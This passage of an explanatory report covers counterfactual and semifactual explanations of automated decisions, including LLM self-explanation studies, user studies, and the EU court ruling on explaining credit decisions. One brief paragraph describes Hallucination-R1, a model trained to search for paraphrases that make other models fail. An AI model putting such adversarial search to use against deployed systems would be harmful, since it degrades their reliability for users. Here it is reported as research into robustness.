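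- *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and judge whether it followed an instruction. Letting the model reason first made GPT-5.1 steadier when the instruction was reworded, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady.

Strong models now seem to be steady on clear questions that they find easy, and less so elsewhere. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that an average score can hide unsteady answers. A model that scores 90% with each of two wordings may have missed different questions each time, so up to 20% of its answers may have switched between right and wrong. On the law school questions, at most 2.8% of GPT-5's answers could have switched in this way, and at most 4.3% for each of the other two models.

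Researchers can also search for the wordings most likely to make a model fail. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that cause other models to fail on questions they had answered correctly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes on any single paraphrase, but the search still found wordings that made them fail.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) returns to the idea of a slope to explain why prompts with the same meaning can give different outputs. It treats the language model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there.

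### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

We can also ask a language model, "What would have changed your decision?" This seems like an easy way to get a counterfactual explanation, and we can test the answer by making the suggested change and running the model again.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In free text, there are too many possible texts to find the smallest change that would alter an answer, so they used three small tables and turned each row into a sentence. In one, the model predicted from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask about all of them and locate the model's decision boundary exactly.

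They then asked each model to change the case so that it would have made the opposite prediction, and tested the changed case in a new conversation. With no limit on their size, the changes nearly always flipped the prediction but were much larger than necessary. o3's changes always worked, but they went too far by 16% of the full range of the data for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. This is like telling the loan applicant that the bank would have refused them if they had no income and no savings, which is true but doesn't show them where the boundary is.

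When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small. On the income data, the share of changes that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36% on average. The loan applicant might now hear that savings of 0.45 would have led to a refusal, although the score would be 0.36 and the bank would still approve. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

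Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. To test whether the boundary moved with the wording of the prompt, they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B. Its predictions changed only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. They also tested whether the models could compare distances. Difficulty with this may have held back the weaker models, but o3 picked the closest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials.

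The remaining explanation is that the models could not predict their own behaviour. None of 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning included an attempt to do so. The samples discussed the boundary as if it belonged to another model that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't inspect. Telling the model to predict its answer to each candidate raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does not reward a model for learning how it would answer in a separate conversation.

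The tasks were artificial, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the results show why a model's own account of what would change its answer needs testing. A search like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed doesn't rely on that account, because it runs the model on each candidate input.

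## From 2018: tests with users and the demands of law

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead or fail to help the person who reads it. Researchers don't often check for this. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method evaluated it with users in any way. Whether an explanation helps its reader has also mattered in law since 2025, when the European Union's highest court ruled on what a company must tell someone about an automated decision.

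### "Even if" arguments from past cases

Semifactual explanations entered AI through case-based reasoning, which handles a new case by looking up similar old ones. A case-based program can justify its decision by showing the most similar past case. Aryal and Keane credit Doyle and colleagues with noticing, in 2004, that a less similar case may be more convincing. Suppose a program recommends sending home a patient with a moderate temperature. A past patient who went home with the same temperature somewhat supports this, but one who went home with a much higher temperature supports it more strongly. This is called an *a fortiori* argument, Latin for "with stronger reason".

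A bank could likewise explain its approval of the applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.5 by pointing to a past customer with income 0.6 and savings 0.45, whose score of 0.27 was just high enough. In the loan model, more income or savings never lowers the score, so the bank must also approve everyone who has at least as much of both as that customer. These applicants fill a box covering 22% of the square. If extra savings sometimes lowered the score, the comparison might sound just as convincing, but it would not prove that these applicants qualify.

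Doyle and colleagues had to specify by hand how convincing each difference between two patients was, and they revised these values halfway through one of their user studies. In a medical test, the cases their method chose made better explanations than the three most similar cases. In 2006, Cummins and Bridge avoided specifying values by hand. They found the past case most similar to the new one but with a different outcome, then chose a case close to it that had the same outcome as the new one. People judged these explanations to be as good as the hand-tuned ones.

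In *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004) also wanted explanations that need little expert knowledge. By 2009 they had a method that fits a simple model to the past cases around the new one, then picks the case closest to that model's decision boundary. Users found these cases more satisfying than the most similar ones and had more confidence in them.

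Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, revived the idea for image classifiers and connected it to the older research on "even if" sentences. Their method, PIECE, finds, inside the classifier, features of a picture that would be unusual in another class. It changes them one by one to values typical of that class, and a second network draws the result. The picture is a counterfactual if PIECE continues until the prediction changes, and a semifactual if it stops just before. One semifactual is a handwritten 9 whose loop is so open that it resembles a 4, although the classifier still labels it a 9.

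### When a true statement discourages people

Kenny and Keane list several advantages of semifactuals. They can soften bad news such as a loan refusal, and they can make a prediction "seem incontestable". Making a prediction seem incontestable is a problem if the decision is wrong, or if the person could do something about it.

The evidence comes from psychology. In 2002, McCloy and Byrne gave people stories such as that of Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People saw his choice as more of a cause when they read that he would have been fine if he had chosen another dessert, and as less of a cause when they read that he would have had the reaction even if he had chosen the banana split, which also contains ice cream. Aryal and Keane conclude from this line of research that semifactuals discourage people from questioning outcomes.

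In the loan model, a true semifactual can do harm. Suppose the bank refuses someone with income 0.4 and savings 0.3 and tells them, "Even if you had doubled your savings, we would have refused." That is correct, because 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The applicant may conclude that saving is pointless, although savings of 0.625 would have been enough. Researchers usually prefer semifactuals that lie far from the case and close to the boundary, so the example they would rate best is also the most likely to mislead.

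Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, reply that semifactuals should explain approvals instead. A bank could tell a successful applicant, "Even if you halve your down payment, we will still accept your application." This avoids the risk of persuading someone to accept a refusal. Their method chooses semifactuals by how much the person would gain, as well as by distance from the case, but somebody has to define that gain for each individual. In their user study, people whose loan had been accepted found semifactuals more useful than counterfactuals. Kenny and Huang also point out that banks have little reason to volunteer such information, since a large down payment lowers their risk.

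This reply deals with one danger but doesn't help people whose applications fail. It may also create a new one, because someone who learns that the bank would have lent them three times as much may borrow more than they can afford.

For refusals, giving the whole range would be more honest than giving one point. The applicant with income 0.4 would learn that the bank refuses them with any savings below 0.625, which also shows where the refusals end. Dandl and colleagues use their boxes this way. They note that the limits of a box can suggest what to change, but that only a counterfactual gives a concrete way to get a different prediction.

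### Liking an explanation and learning from it

People can find an explanation helpful without getting better at predicting the model's results, so a good experiment measures both. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) describes a design by Celar and Byrne for comparing counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which state what led to the result. People first rate how helpful each explanation is. Then they predict the results for cases shown without explanations.

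People's own ratings often don't match their measured performance. In the earlier studies of single counterfactuals that Röber and colleagues reviewed, the ratings were consistently favourable, but only some of the studies that measured performance found an improvement.

Several recent results consist only of ratings. For the CounterEval dataset, Marharyta Domnich of the University of Tartu had more than 200 people rate counterfactual explanations for qualities such as clarity, completeness, fairness and realism. According to *Doktoritöö*, an article on her doctoral thesis from ERR Novaator, part of Estonia's public broadcaster, satisfaction depended most on whether an explanation seemed realistic and inspired trust. People with a medical or technical background often preferred more detail, while others cared more about simplicity. Language models such as GPT-4 could reproduce the ratings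 with an accuracy of up to 85–90%. That makes ratings easy to collect, but neither a person nor a language model can tell from a counterfactual's plausibility whether it would have changed the prediction.

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) also measured satisfaction, comparing physicians with patient proxies (people who stand in for patients) in medical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that describe causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactuals.

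Counterfactuals don't always get good ratings. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared several kinds of help for people making loan decisions. Those who saw counterfactuals understood the AI's information less well than those who saw its output without an explanation, and understood their explanations less well than those who saw which features mattered. The comments were more divided, with six participants calling counterfactuals helpful and easy to read and twelve complaining that the feature-based explanations were hard to understand, for example because they gave no reasoning.

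Rules may work better than examples. *Features of Explainability* (2022) cites a study in which people saw either a rule or an example that contrasted the system's decision with the alternative. The rules were more effective, helping people identify the feature that had decided the case and increasing their sense of understanding.

Röber and colleagues tested importance scores, single counterfactuals and ranges of counterfactuals in one experiment. They assigned 236 people to one of these three kinds of explanation or to a control group without any. Everyone estimated house prices from ten features with the help of an AI model. There were three rounds:

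- In the first, people saw the AI's prediction and their explanation, then estimated the true price. Errors were smaller in all three groups with explanations, but only the group with ranges did significantly better than the control group.
- In the second, they saw only the house, and estimated both its true price and what the AI would predict. No explanation made a significant difference.
- In the third, they chose between the AI's prediction and their own. The group with ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the control group, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

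The evidence does not fully support the paper's claim of a clear victory for ranges in both understanding and trust. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and single counterfactuals also came close to a significant advantage over the control group (p = 0.079). The first round is a doubtful test of understanding because the AI tended to be more accurate than the participants, so people could improve their estimates by staying close to its prediction. The second round tested more directly whether participants had learned how the model behaves, and the explanations did not help there. Greater trust helped in this study because the AI was good at the task, but the same explanations could make people follow a bad model.

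Stable regions have had even less testing. The ranges in this experiment contained inputs with a different prediction, so they did not describe how far a house could change without changing its prediction. The Anchors study with 26 students, described earlier, came closer by testing whether people could predict the model's output from a rule, but those rules had to hold only about 95% of the time. None of these experiments gave people a box with a precision of 1 or a region that a verifier had proved stable, and Dandl and colleagues compared their boxes only by computed measures such as coverage. It is therefore unclear whether people value the difference between "nearly always" and "always", or whether they realise that a box covers combinations of changes.

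### What a company has to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her too great a risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which calls her CK. When CK asked how the agency had reached her rating, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was very good.

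A court in Vienna had to decide what information the agency still had to give CK. The court's expert proposed a list that included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data would receive the same value. These intervals are stable ranges, since changing her data within one of them would not have changed her score.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the law required so much. In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because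 neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complicated. The main purpose of the right is to let people state their view of the decision and contest it.

In paragraph 62, the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Such information can suffice, but the Court did not rule that it always does or that a company must provide it. The sentence is part of the reasoning, not the formal ruling. The Court's press release uses similarly cautious wording, saying that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

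The Court's wording suits counterfactuals, although the Court does not use the term, and it could also suit stable ranges. A single counterfactual might still fall short, because the Court requires that people can understand which of their data the company used, and a counterfactual that changes only savings leaves out income.

The Court ruled that a company can't withhold the information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. The company has to show the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services firms about the judgment.

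According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a revised EU directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers request an explanation and a human review whenever a credit check involves automated processing of their data. The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on such processing.

### Evidence that a decision is wrong

An explanation could meet the Court's standard and still not help CK show that the refusal was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation. Someone who accepts that a refusal was correct may want recourse, a way to change their circumstances and get a different decision. Someone who thinks it was incorrect wants to contest it, and needs evidence that the decision was wrong by the bank's own standards.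 The paper won a best paper award at a 2026 conference on AI, ethics and society (MCML, *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Work on Algorithmic Contestability*, 2026).

Their main example comes from German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved 1,382. It seems absurd to refuse the smaller loan and approve the larger, and the applicant might take this as proof that the refusal was wrong. But the comparison shows only that the tree made a mistake somewhere, and the mistake could be the approval. (Freiesleben and colleagues let the tree grow without limit to get an overfitted model. It was right for 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right for about 70%.)

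They make the argument precise with an artificial bank that uses one feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1. An applicant's true chance of repaying equals x, and the bank wants to approve people whose chance is above 0.5. But its model estimates the chance as 2x up to x = 0.5 and as 2 − 2x above that, so the bank approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Here are three applicants, with the numbers in the first row slightly adapted:

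| Applicant | Explanation | Why it looks wrong | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.20, refused | Counterfactual: approved at 0.26 | Similar people get different decisions | The approval at 0.26 |
| x = 0.60, approved | LIME: a higher x lowers the estimate | Better applicants should score higher | In the estimates, but no decision within 0.1 is wrong |
| x = 0.55, approved | Anchor: approved from 0.25 to 0.75 | People below 0.5 should be refused | The approvals below 0.5 |

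The bank decided correctly about all three. The last row also applies to proven stable regions. A verifier could prove that the bank approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, but if applicants are evenly spread, half of those approvals would be mistakes.

Freiesleben and colleagues call such conflicts a very weak signal, since most models make errors somewhere. That seems too dismissive in the German applicant's case. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision, exactly one of the two decisions is wrong, so someone at the bank has good reason to look again. But this reasoning doesn't work for every close counterfactual, because any threshold separates people who are almost identical. The loan model refuses a score of 0.249 and approves one of 0.251 without making an error. The German case is suspicious mainly because asking for more money helped.

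Freiesleben and colleagues look for other kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision. The most straightforward is a mistake in the data. If the bank records the income of this report's usual loan applicant as 0.3 instead of 0.8, the applicant's score is 0.15 and the bank refuses the loan, but with the correct income the score would be 0.40. The bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. People should therefore be able to see the data used about them and to run the model on a limited number of changed inputs.

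A stable region would help here too. With savings of 0.5, the bank refuses anyone whose income is below 0.5. If the applicant's true income were 0.4, correcting the record would not change the decision, so they would not need to bother.

Disagreement among equally good models is another kind of evidence. Suppose a bank trains 100 models on the same data in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. Either the 30 or the 70 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. The disagreement shows that the decision depended partly on luck, but not which models are right. By the strict standard that the paper applies to counterfactuals, it doesn't prove the refusal wrong either.

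People may also have relevant facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating could produce early drafts or a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that additional facts never increase the average number of mistakes in ideal decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 50%, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank requires a chance of repayment above 90%, and 100 applicants each appear to have a 94% chance. It approves them all, and about 6 default. New facts reveal that 50 of them have a 99% chance and the other 50 an 89% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, most of whom would have repaid, and makes about 45 mistakes instead of 6. It may still be better off, because a default costs it much more than a lost customer.

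Providing all this evidence would burden companies, which would have to train extra models, might reveal commercial secrets, and would need staff to read what people send in. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that if a company can't support people who want to contest its decisions, automating those decisions at all may be questionable.

They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such evidence, and that a counterfactual or similar explanation alone should not be enough for a company to comply. Paragraph 62 of the judgment doesn't contradict them, because it concerns what makes an explanation intelligible, not what proves a decision wrong. The Court also treats the right to check one's own data as separate from the right to an explanation. CK could use both rights to look for an error in her data and then find out whether it was large enough to have changed the result.
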